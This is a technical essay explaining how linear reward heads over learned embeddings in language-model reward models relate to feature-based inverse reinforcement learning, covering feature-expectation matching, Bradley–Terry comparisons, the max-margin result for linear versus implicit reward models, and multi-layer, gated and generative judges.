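# Linear reward heads over learned embeddings, and what they inherit from feature-based inverse reinforcement learning

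## The linear reward in classic inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward exactly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour. In the classic version, the reward was a weighted sum of features, which are numerical descriptions of a situation that a designer chose in advance. Many current systems keep the weighted sum but take the features from a trained neural network. The best-known examples are the reward models that developers use to train language models. The early papers proved guarantees for the weighted sum and also found where it fails. How many of these results still hold for learned features depends on what the proofs assumed about the features.

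### Policies, rewards and discounting

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (such as a car's position on the road), actions (such as steering left or right), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state.

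A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, which keeps infinite sums of rewards finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10; with γ = 0.99, it adds up to 100. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards it collects, averaged over starting states and all later randomness.

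Ordinary reinforcement learning takes R and looks for the policy with the highest value, while inverse reinforcement learning infers R from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was the first paper to introduce the inverse problem formally, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also point out that people want the inferred reward for quite different purposes. Someone who wants to find out what a driver values needs the driver's real reward, but an engineer who wants a machine to imitate the driver can use any reward that leads to good imitation. The classic guarantees are for this second use.

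### The reward as a weighted sum

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and perhaps a slight fondness for the middle lane, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that, although they could drive competently, they could not confidently write down the trade-off. So they split the reward in two. A designer lists what might matter, in the form of a feature map φ that turns each state s into a vector of k numbers between 0 and 1. How much each item matters is a separate question, and the answer is a weight vector w with one coefficient per feature:

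R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The designer fixes φ, and only w is unknown. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reviews several other early methods that also built the reward from hand-selected features.

In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, a car travelled down a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any lane or off the road on either side. Of the fifteen features describing its situation, five marked its position (one for each lane and one for each side off the road), and ten marked the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, in steps of one car length, with zero meaning a collision. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in a chosen style, and the algorithm then searched for a policy that drove similarly. For a "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first and then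 preferred the right lane, the fitted weights included −0.0767 for a collision and +0.0318 for the right lane. For a "nasty" style, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.2340.

### Why a policy's value is w · μ

The linear form makes it easy to work out how good a policy is. Call the states that a policy π passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its value is the expectation of

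R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Now put w · φ(s) in place of R(s). Every term contains the same w, so w comes out of the sum. Since w is fixed and only the states are random, w comes out of the expectation too. This leaves

value of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the feature expectations of the policy. It is a vector of k numbers, each the discounted total of one feature that the policy collects on average. (Successor features, a later idea, are the same quantity computed from a given state and action onward.) The vector depends on the policy, the environment and φ but not on w, so two policies with the same μ have the same value under every reward of this form, even if they behave differently.

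The guarantee follows in two lines. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations and μ those of an apprentice, and suppose the straight-line distance between them, ‖μ_E − μ‖, is at most ε. The gap in value between the two is

|w · μ_E − w · μ| = |w · (μ_E − μ)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_E − μ‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds for any w of length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which implies this bound. An apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if nobody has learned w.

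For example, take two features, one that marks being in the right lane and one that marks driving too close to the car in front, and let γ be 0.9, so that neither entry of μ can exceed 10. The expert has μ_E = (8.0, 1.0) and the apprentice has μ = (7.7, 1.4). The difference is (0.3, −0.4), with length √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the true weights are w = (0.5, −0.5), the expert's driving has a value of 3.5 and the apprentice's 3.15, a loss of 0.35. Among weight vectors of length 1, w = (0.6, −0.8) gives the largest loss, exactly 0.5, because it points in the same direction as the difference. With w = (0.5, 0.5), the apprentice's value is 0.05 higher than the expert's.

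### How many demonstrations, and how the algorithm matches them

In practice nobody knows μ_E exactly. One estimates it by averaging the discounted feature sums over m recorded trajectories of the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that the whole procedure ends with a policy within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, to each entry of μ separately. This works because each entry lies between 0 and 1 once multiplied by (1 − γ). Adding up the failure probabilities for all k entries gives the 2k inside the logarithm. Keeping every entry within ε/(2√k) of its true value keeps the straight-line distance below ε/2, and this step gives the factor k in front of the logarithm. The other half of ε is left for the algorithm's own error.

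With the simulator's 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a worst-case bound of about 77,000 trajectories, but the driving experiment used only one. In Abbeel and Ng's other experiment, a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, a few trajectories brought the apprentice close to the expert. Methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of trajectories needed scales. It grows slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

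The algorithm itself alternates between guessing and checking:

1. Start with any policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the w of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ, compute its μ, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm stops after on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds and outputs a collection of policies. Some mixture of these policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, and an agent can carry out the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. Alternatively, the designer can look through the collection and pick a policy by hand, as Abbeel and Ng did for the driving styles. The last w has no special status. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly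 that the algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward, and that the guarantee depends only on matching the feature expectations.

Abbeel and Ng's own results support this. In the nice style, the driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the fitted weights for the two were 0.0078 and 0.0077. The driver stated no preference between going off the road on the left and on the right, but the weights were −0.0439 for the left and −0.0035 for the right. The learned policy still kept to the right lane 60.4% of the time, against the driver's 59.8%, and it hardly ever hit anything. Abbeel and Ng write that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", which is fair for the collisions, but it would be unwise to read much more into the weights.

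### When the true reward lies outside the span

All of this assumes that the true reward lies in the span of the features, meaning that it equals w · φ(s) for some w. If it does not, the reward can be written as w · φ(s) plus an error term. Abbeel and Ng state that the apprentice's performance then degrades gracefully, falling short of the expert's by at most an extra O(‖error‖∞), where ‖error‖∞ is the largest error in any single state.

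The degradation is graceful only if the error is small everywhere. The O( ) hides a constant that depends on γ. An error of at most e per step adds up to at most e/(1 − γ) over a run. It can overstate the apprentice's return and understate the expert's at the same time, so the extra loss can reach 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20e for γ = 0.9 and 200e for γ = 0.99.

Suppose, then, that the designer forgot pedestrians. A state with a pedestrian in the road and a state without one now have the same φ, although the true reward is −1 in the first and 0 in the second. No w can give them different rewards. The best compromise, −0.5 for both, is wrong by 0.5 in each, and with γ = 0.9 the extra loss may be as large as 10. But 10 is also the whole distance between the best and the worst value that rewards between −1 and 0 allow, so the bound has stopped promising anything. Nor do more demonstrations help.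 The expert may brake for a thousand pedestrians, and the algorithm will record only lanes and distances. (At the other extreme, as Abbeel and Ng observe, a separate feature for every state and action would put every reward function in the span, at the price of an enormous k.)

### Many weights explain the same behaviour

A second weakness would remain even with perfect features. Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and called the size of that set a key issue. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set out the argument. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the agent does there, so one action can be better than another only because of the states it leads to. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under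 any other. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards.

Setting w = 0 makes every reward zero, so every inequality holds as 0 ≥ 0 and the reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell's heuristic remedy was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible.

The scale of w is arbitrary as well. If w satisfies the inequalities, so does 2w, and the limit of 1 on the length of w is a convention of the method with no basis in the behaviour. Sometimes the zero point is arbitrary too. The simulated car is always in exactly one of five positions, so adding 0.1 to all five position weights raises the reward of every state by 0.1 without changing the ranking of policies. The positive weight on the right lane therefore means little by itself, because only its differences from the other four position weights affect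 how the car drives.

This ambiguity does not harm an apprentice that matches μ_E, but it can harm one that maximises a fitted reward. In the earlier example, the expert has μ_E = (8.0, 1.0) and the true weights are (0.5, −0.5). Suppose that no available policy scores higher than the expert's 3.5 under these weights. A third driver, who never leaves the right lane and follows too closely half the time, has feature expectations (10.0, 5.0). Under the weights (2/3, −1/3), the expert's policy and the third driver's are both worth exactly 5. If no other policy is worth more, both are optimal under those weights, and a program that maximised the fitted reward could choose the third driver's. That policy is worth 2.5 under the true weights, a loss of 1.0, compared with 0.35 for the imperfect apprentice above.

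### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) replaced the search for an optimal policy with a probability model whose fit also matches feature expectations. The model gives each path the probability exp(w · f)/Z(w), where f is the undiscounted sum of the features along the path and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely. They fit w by maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths, w · f̃ − log Z(w), where f̃ is the average feature sum in the demonstrations. The gradient of log Z(w) is the average of f over all paths, weighted by their probability under the model, so the gradient of the whole objective is f̃ minus the model's feature expectations. At the maximum this gradient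 is zero, so the two match and the Abbeel and Ng guarantee applies, whatever the true weights are.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features for things like road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a rule that chose the fastest route. Maximum causal entropy, a later refinement that handles random transitions properly, was the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning by 2022 (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

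The probability model determines a single distribution over behaviour, but generally not a single reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to construct the rewards that remain possible. Each is the logarithm of the policy's probability for each action, plus any function of the current state, minus the discounted expected value of that function at the next state. All of these rewards produce the same maximum-entropy policy. A fixed feature map narrows the choice to rewards in its span; without one, narrowing it requires different data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that behaviour under two distinct discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. They proved this for agents that follow the entropy model, and Skalse and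 Abate stress that real people follow no simple model of this kind exactly. The matching guarantee assumes less about the expert, since it promises performance close to the expert's even if the expert is not optimal by any standard.

### Learning from comparisons: the Bradley–Terry model

People can also reveal what they value by comparing two options and naming the better one. The usual model for such data is one that R.A. Bradley and M.E. Terry published in 1952. In the form given by the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Bradley-Terry model*, every object has a positive strength τ, and a judge prefers object i to object j with probability τᵢ/(τᵢ + τⱼ). Write r for the logarithm of the strength and divide top and bottom by τᵢ, and this becomes

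P(i preferred to j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in r. If r is a reward, then the probability of preferring one option depends only on how much more reward it has. In 1973 A. Springall made the log-strength a weighted sum of measured variables, r = w · φ, three decades before Abbeel and Ng wrote their reward the same way. The probability is then the logistic function of w · (φᵢ − φⱼ).

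The same calculation applies to the expert's and the apprentice's driving, with their accumulated features in place of φ. At w = (0.5, −0.5) the rewards differ by 0.35, so a judge should prefer the expert's driving about 59% of the time. Doubling the weights raises this to 67%. The scale of the weights therefore measures how consistently people choose, whereas it had no meaning for optimal behaviour. The other gaps remain. Anything that adds the same amount to both options' rewards cancels, so comparisons never fix the zero point. If the compared options never differ along some direction of the feature space, the data don't constrain the weight along that direction. As before, a feature that nobody listed gets no weight.

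### The conditions behind the guarantee

The proof that matching feature expectations is good enough requires four conditions. Abbeel and Ng could assume most of them held because a designer had written the features and the simulator took little compute to run.

1. The features are known and fixed. The same φ describes the expert and the apprentice, and it does not change while anyone fits w or trains the policy. If φ moves, μ_E and μ are measurements in different units and the distance between them means nothing.

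2. The true reward lies in the span of the features. Where it does not, the loss grows with the largest error in any state, multiplied by the length of the horizon.

3. Somebody can measure the feature expectations of the policy in question. The bound concerns μ for the policy that will actually run, on the states that this policy will actually visit. Measurements on the expert's trajectories do not supply it.

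4. The policy matches the expert instead of maximising one fitted w. Matching protects against every w of length at most 1 simultaneously, whereas a maximiser depends on the particular w it has, and the demonstrations may fit that w no better than many others.

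## How a language-model reward model turns text into a score

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To bring its responses closer to what people want, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher numbers. In the most common design, the number is again a weighted sum of features. A network with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters computes these features, which no designer has listed or given names like "right lane" or "collision".

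### From text to a number

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives code for the standard design. The computation runs as follows:

1. Join the prompt x and the response y into one text and split it into tokens.
2. Run the tokens through the backbone, which is an ordinary language model. For every token it produces an internal vector, the hidden state. A language model would normally turn these vectors into predictions of the next token, but the reward model has no use for the predictions.
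3. Keep the hidden state at the last real token and discard the others. This vector is the embedding φ(x, y).
4. Multiply the embedding by the weight vector w of the linear head and add a constant b.

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) + b

The reward model uses the last token's hidden state because each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so no earlier one can reflect the whole response. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for reading the last token in its reward model. The token must be the last real one because software adds padding to the shorter texts when it processes several at once.

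The head is tiny compared with the backbone. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built an early reward model of this kind on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and embeddings of 1,280 numbers, so the head had one weight for about every 600,000 parameters in the backbone. If the backbone gives two responses the same embedding, no choice of w can give them different scores, just as no choice of w could help the designer who forgot to include a feature for pedestrians.

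In the driving example, every state along the road had a reward. A standard reward model instead scores a finished response once, so the discounted sum has a single term, and a language model's feature expectations μ are the average embedding of the responses it writes.

### Only the difference of two embeddings enters the loss

The training data are comparisons. For some prompt x, a person preferred the response y⁺ to the response y⁻. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the two embeddings, and r⁺ and r⁻ for the two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this choice is σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the logistic function, and training minimises the average of −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) over all the comparisons. With a linear head,

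r⁺ − r⁻ = (w · h⁺ + b) − (w · h⁻ + b) = w · (h⁺ − h⁻)

If the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred response is ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. With a frozen backbone, minimizing this loss is logistic regression on the vector h⁺ − h⁻.

The constant b cancels, and so does anything that the prompt contributes equally to both embeddings. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a chemistry question and subtracting 5 from the score of every poem would not change the loss. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore don't determine the zero point for each prompt. If a chemistry answer scores 3 and a poem scores 1, nothing in the data implies that the chemistry answer is better. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all prompts together, which fixes the overall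 level and scale but not the level for each prompt.

The comparisons are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts. When the researchers did the task, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers even less often, 38% of the time when judging positive sentiment and 46% when judging summaries of Reddit posts.

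### Training the backbone and the head together

In classic inverse reinforcement learning φ stayed put while the algorithm looked for w. Developers of reward models can do the same by freezing the backbone, but usually they train the backbone as well. If one training step changes the weights by Δw and the embedding of some response by Δh, its score changes by

Δw · h + w · Δh + Δw · Δh

The first term is the familiar one, in which the weights change and the features stay fixed. The second comes from changes to the backbone. To lower the loss, gradient descent pushes the preferred response's embedding in the direction of w and the rejected response's embedding in the opposite direction. Because all texts share the backbone's parameters, this also moves the embeddings of unrelated responses, by an amount that depends on the network's architecture.

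The initial value of the head's weights, w, now matters in a way it did not before. Ziegler and colleagues initialized w randomly, so the first gradient to reach the backbone lies along a random direction. The backbone then partly learns to move the embeddings of good responses in that direction.

Feature-based inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the features are fixed and that the true reward lies in their span. The first condition fails while the backbone is being trained, but it holds again once training ends, because the finished reward model has one φ and one w. The second condition loses most of its content when the features are learned. Any reward function r is linear in its features if φ has the single entry r(x, y) and w = 1. A sufficiently flexible backbone can move a long way towards this trivial solution, so we can infer very little from the linear last step about which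 rewards a jointly trained model can express. With a frozen backbone, the linear form is a real restriction, and the true reward may not satisfy it.

The extra freedom also makes it easier to fit the noise in the comparisons. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Ziegler and colleagues did the same in 2019.

### Where the linear head came from

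Abbeel and Ng used the same formula in inverse reinforcement learning, but reward-model developers describe a different origin for it in their papers.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Citing Ng and Russell, they describe inverse reinforcement learning as a method for tasks that somebody can demonstrate. They asked for comparisons because people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They say their approach follows work from 2012 and 2014 by Akrour and colleagues, who also learned from comparisons and assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features.

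Christiano and colleagues kept the comparisons but dropped the linear assumption. Their reward was a deep neural network that took observations and actions directly as input. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring a clip depended on its total predicted reward. In their review of related work, they note that their method could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot play a game to maximise the human's reward, but the form of their reward does not come from that framework.

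Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues use a linear head and cite a source for it. Because the reward model "needs to understand language", they initialize it as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding, "following Radford et al. (2018)". Radford et al. train a network to predict text and then fine-tune it on a supervised task. One would add the same kind of head for any such task with a numerical output, whether or not the number represents a reward.

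Later papers usually cite Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, for this design. Yang and colleagues cite it for the conventional linear head, and Razin, Lin and colleagues cite it in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) for what they call the explicit reward model.

The comparisons come from a line of research that once used hand-coded linear rewards, but the linear form disappeared in 2017 and returned through fine-tuning practice. It would probably have returned anyway, because a neural network that outputs an unbounded number usually ends in a linear layer.

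The mathematical relation is much closer. If only two paths are possible, the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, with the sum of features along each path in place of the embedding. If four paths are possible, it is the model that Ziegler and colleagues fitted to choices among four texts. A theorem about w for a given φ therefore applies to any linear head that meets the theorem's conditions, regardless of where developers got the head from.

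### What one training step does to an unseen response

The point of a reward model is to score responses that nobody has compared. Razin and colleagues worked out how a single training step affects such a response. They assume a frozen backbone, so that only w changes. One step of gradient descent on the pair (y⁺, y⁻), with step size η, adds η · g · (h⁺ − h⁻) to the weights, where g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice. An unseen response with embedding h̄ therefore changes its score by

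Δr = η · g · h̄ · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The formula depends on the unseen response only through its embedding, and the score rises if that embedding has a larger inner product with h⁺ than with h⁻.

For example, let h⁺ = (1, 0, 1) and h⁻ = (0, 1, 1), start at w = 0 and take η = 1. For the sake of illustration, suppose that the first coordinate marks a direct answer, the second an evasive one and the third politeness. Both scores are 0 at the start, so g = 0.5, and the step gives

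w = 0.5 · (1, −1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 0)

The score of an unseen response with embedding (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) rises by 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.35. A second step on the same pair raises it by only 0.19, because the preferred response is now ahead by 1, which lowers g to 0.27.

Politeness gets no weight, because the two responses were equally polite, although people may care about it a great deal. The starting point makes things worse. Suppose that the head had begun, as heads usually do, with random weights, and that these happened to be (0, 0, 0.3). The step would change the first two weights exactly as before and leave the third at 0.3. The unseen response would then score 0.62, of which 0.27 would come from a weight that no comparison had ever touched. (How far the comparisons vary along each direction of the embedding, or their coverage, determines how serious this problem is.)

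When the backbone is trainable, the same terms remain, and changes in the embeddings add others. Razin and colleagues say these extra terms are harder to interpret because they depend on the architecture. The researchers leave the extra terms out of their theory and test by experiment whether its predictions still hold.

### The max-margin theorem

What happens if one repeats the step many times? Suppose that some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly. Lengthening it always lowers the loss a little more, so w grows without limit and never settles. Its direction does settle, however. By a theorem that Soudry and colleagues published in 2018, it converges to the max-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest vector u satisfying

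u · (h⁺ − h⁻) ≥ 1 for every training pair

In the example with a single pair this vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so politeness still counts for nothing in the limit.

Razin and colleagues use this result to compare linear heads with implicit reward models. An implicit reward model has no head of its own. It computes the reward from the probabilities that a language model π gives to the response, compared with those of a reference model, normally the same language model before training:

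r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Here β is a fixed positive number. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Both kinds of reward model can use the same language model, data and loss, and then they differ only in how they compute the score.

The theorem has several assumptions:

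- The hidden states stay fixed. Training changes only w in the linear head, and in the implicit model only the matrix that turns hidden states into token predictions.
- Every response in the training data is a single token.
- Both kinds of reward model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- The step size is small enough relative to the lengths of the hidden states.

Under these assumptions, both models end up fitting the training data perfectly. On new pairs made of single tokens that do not appear in any training response, the implicit model's accuracy stays at chance, 0.5, throughout training. From some point in training onwards, the linear head correctly ranks every one of these pairs that the max-margin vector ranks correctly, and possibly others.

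The implicit model fails on tokens that never appeared as responses in training because its prediction matrix has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. For single-token responses, the difference between the two rewards depends only on the rows for y⁺ and y⁻, because the term that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels. Training therefore changes only those two rows. Tokens that never appeared as responses keep their original rows, so any two of them start with equal rewards and stay tied. A linear head uses a single weight vector for all responses, so what it learns from one pair carries over to any response with a suitable embedding.

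The theorem is a result about w for a given φ, like Abbeel and Ng's. It implies only that the linear head will rank new responses at least as well as the max-margin vector, which may rank them badly if the embedding is poor. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit, which is doubtful for real comparisons with a frozen backbone. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for summaries and had embeddings of 1,280 numbers. Their labels were noisy, so a single weight vector is very unlikely to agree with all of them. If none does, the loss has its minimum at a finite w, and the argument about the limiting direction does not apply.

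### Paraphrases and changes of subject

Razin and colleagues then tested the prediction with the backbone trainable and with responses of ordinary length. In the first experiment, the prompts were questions about whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which counted as preferred, and four that disagreed. They built both kinds of reward model from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained each with three random seeds. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the linear heads had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit models had an accuracy of 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new prompts.

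With an accuracy of 0.02, the implicit models did far worse than guessing and ranked nearly every paraphrased pair the wrong way round. The analysis of a single training step offers an explanation. For an implicit model, the step's effect on an unseen response depends on whether that response contains the same tokens as the training responses. If two tokens are both plausible in the same place, raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other, so rewarding "yes" can make "sure" less likely.

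The second set of experiments was closer to practice and used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on either UltraFeedback, which contains comparisons from general chat, or RewardMATH, which contains mathematics problems. They measured how often each reward model picked the preferred response of a pair. For the models trained on chat, they changed the wording by paraphrasing or by translating into French and Spanish, and they changed the subject to mathematics and code.

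| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind as in training | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Changed wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Changed subject | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same kind as in training | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Changed subject | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The linear head does better than the implicit reward when the wording changes, as the theory predicts, but not when the subject changes. After training on chat, it is ten points worse than the implicit reward on mathematics and code, and after training on mathematics, both are close to guessing on chat and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for the cases in which implicit rewards do better.

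The perfect score on paraphrases is also not typical. In the chat experiment, the linear heads lost almost nine points under paraphrasing and translation. A linear head can be insensitive to a change of wording only to the extent that the embedding is. The first experiment required learning only one distinction, agreement against disagreement, which a pretrained language model presumably represents very clearly. The qualities that make one chat response better than another are more varied, and their representation seems to depend more on the response's wording.

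Another possible reason for the gap was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, which may be harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the linear heads, but couldn't produce any correct routes. The explanation therefore fails for this task at least, because the implicit models learned to recognise correct answers without learning to write them.

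### Heads with more than one layer

Nothing forces the last step to be linear. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared several heads for a reward model that scores responses about images, all on the same backbone of 7 billion parameters. A two-layer head multiplies the embedding by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and then takes a weighted sum:

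r = w₂ · s(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The best choice for s was SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and takes large negative ones close to zero. On VL-Reward Bench, this head was 76.5% accurate, compared with 71.2% for a single linear layer. On MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, the accuracies were 92.9% and 87.1%.

Zhang and colleagues write that the single linear layer gives the worst results, but their four-layer head scored lower on VL-Reward Bench, at 69.1%. They also tested a two-layer head without the nonlinear function s. Multiplying by a matrix and then by a vector is the same as multiplying by a single vector, so this head can express exactly the same rewards as a single linear layer. It still scored 0.5 points higher than the linear layer on the first benchmark and 2.9 points higher on the second. These gains must come from the course of training or from chance.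 The SiLU head's advantage is larger, at 5 to 6 points on both benchmarks, and probably real, but a change of parametrisation alone produced about half that gain on the second benchmark.

A two-layer head still ends in a weighted sum, so it keeps the linear form of the classic theory if we count its first layer as part of the feature map. The features are then s(W₁h + b₁), and the weight vector is w₂. In Yang and colleagues' reward model, which also has a two-layer head with SiLU, this replaces the 2,560-number embedding with a feature vector of 1,024 numbers. However, freezing the backbone no longer fixes the features, because the head's first layer is trained on the comparisons.

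Yang and colleagues' design departs further from the classic form by reading all the candidate responses to a prompt in one sequence and taking an embedding at the end of each. The later candidates' embeddings therefore depend on the earlier candidates. This design raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% on one backbone and from 63.0% to 65.1% on another, and it made scoring four candidates up to 3.9 times faster. However, φ is no longer a function of the prompt and response alone. The same response can receive different scores when it appears with different candidates, so a policy's feature expectations are undefined until someone specifies the rest of the sequence.

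### Several objectives and a gate

A reward model can also have one head for each of several objectives, such as correctness and safety, and combine their scores. One way to combine them is a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and outputs a coefficient for each objective. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, works this way. Let w_j be the linear head for objective j and g_j(x) its coefficient for the prompt x. Then

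r(x, y) = Σ g_j(x) (w_j · h) = (Σ g_j(x) w_j) · h

For any one prompt, this reward is still linear, with the sum in brackets as its weight vector, but that vector changes from prompt to prompt. Abbeel and Ng's proof took w out of an expectation, which requires w to be constant, so the step fails when the expectation runs over prompts. Two language models could have the same average embedding over all prompts and still earn different average rewards. Using the products g_j(x) · h as the features repairs the proof as long as the gate is fixed, because the reward is linear in those products with constant weights, but it multiplies the length of the feature vector by the number of objectives.

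Other models with several objectives don't use linear heads. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for the questions that reviewers ask about scientific papers. It judges whether a question took effort, cites evidence and concerns the actual content of the paper. The last 50 hidden states of a frozen language model are averaged, and a separate small transformer for each criterion turns this average into a yes or a no. The score is the number of yeses, from 0 to 3. These heads had a mean accuracy of 72%, while simpler multilayer heads reached at most 67%. Training the backbone as well added only one point. These differences are not very precise, because there were only 572 annotated questions, but the form of the head seems to have mattered more here than whether the backbone was trained.

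### Judges that answer in words

A generative judge is a language model without a reward head. It takes the prompt and the responses as input and generates text stating which response is better, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. In the simplest version, the input is one response and a question about whether it is good, and the reward is the probability of the token "Yes".

This simplest version is closer to a linear head than it looks. A language model computes a number for each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's row of weights. The logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No" is therefore

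(u_Yes − u_No) · h

where u_Yes and u_No are the two rows. This is a linear reward whose weight vector comes from learning to predict text. Razin and colleagues tested judges of this type and found that their main conclusions about linear heads hold for them too. If the judge first writes out its reasoning, the resemblance ends, because the final hidden state depends on the text that the judge happened to write, and a second run may give a different score.

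Which approach is more accurate depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared a scalar reward model with R1-Reward, a judge model that generates long reasoning before it chooses. On Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 82.2% and the scalar model 64.5%. The gap was especially large on safety and bias questions, where R1-Reward scored 99.6% and the scalar model 42.9%. On VL-Reward Bench, the scalar model scored higher, with 75.6% against 71.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a scalar model could catch up on safety and code with suitable training data. They chose to develop a scalar model because it is simpler and takes less compute to run during reinforcement learning.

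They describe the scalar model in this comparison as having a linear head, but its score of 75.6% matches that of the two-layer head with SiLU in their test of different heads. The single linear layer scored 70.3% in that test by the same measure, the average over task categories. The comparison with R1-Reward may therefore overstate how well a linear head performs.

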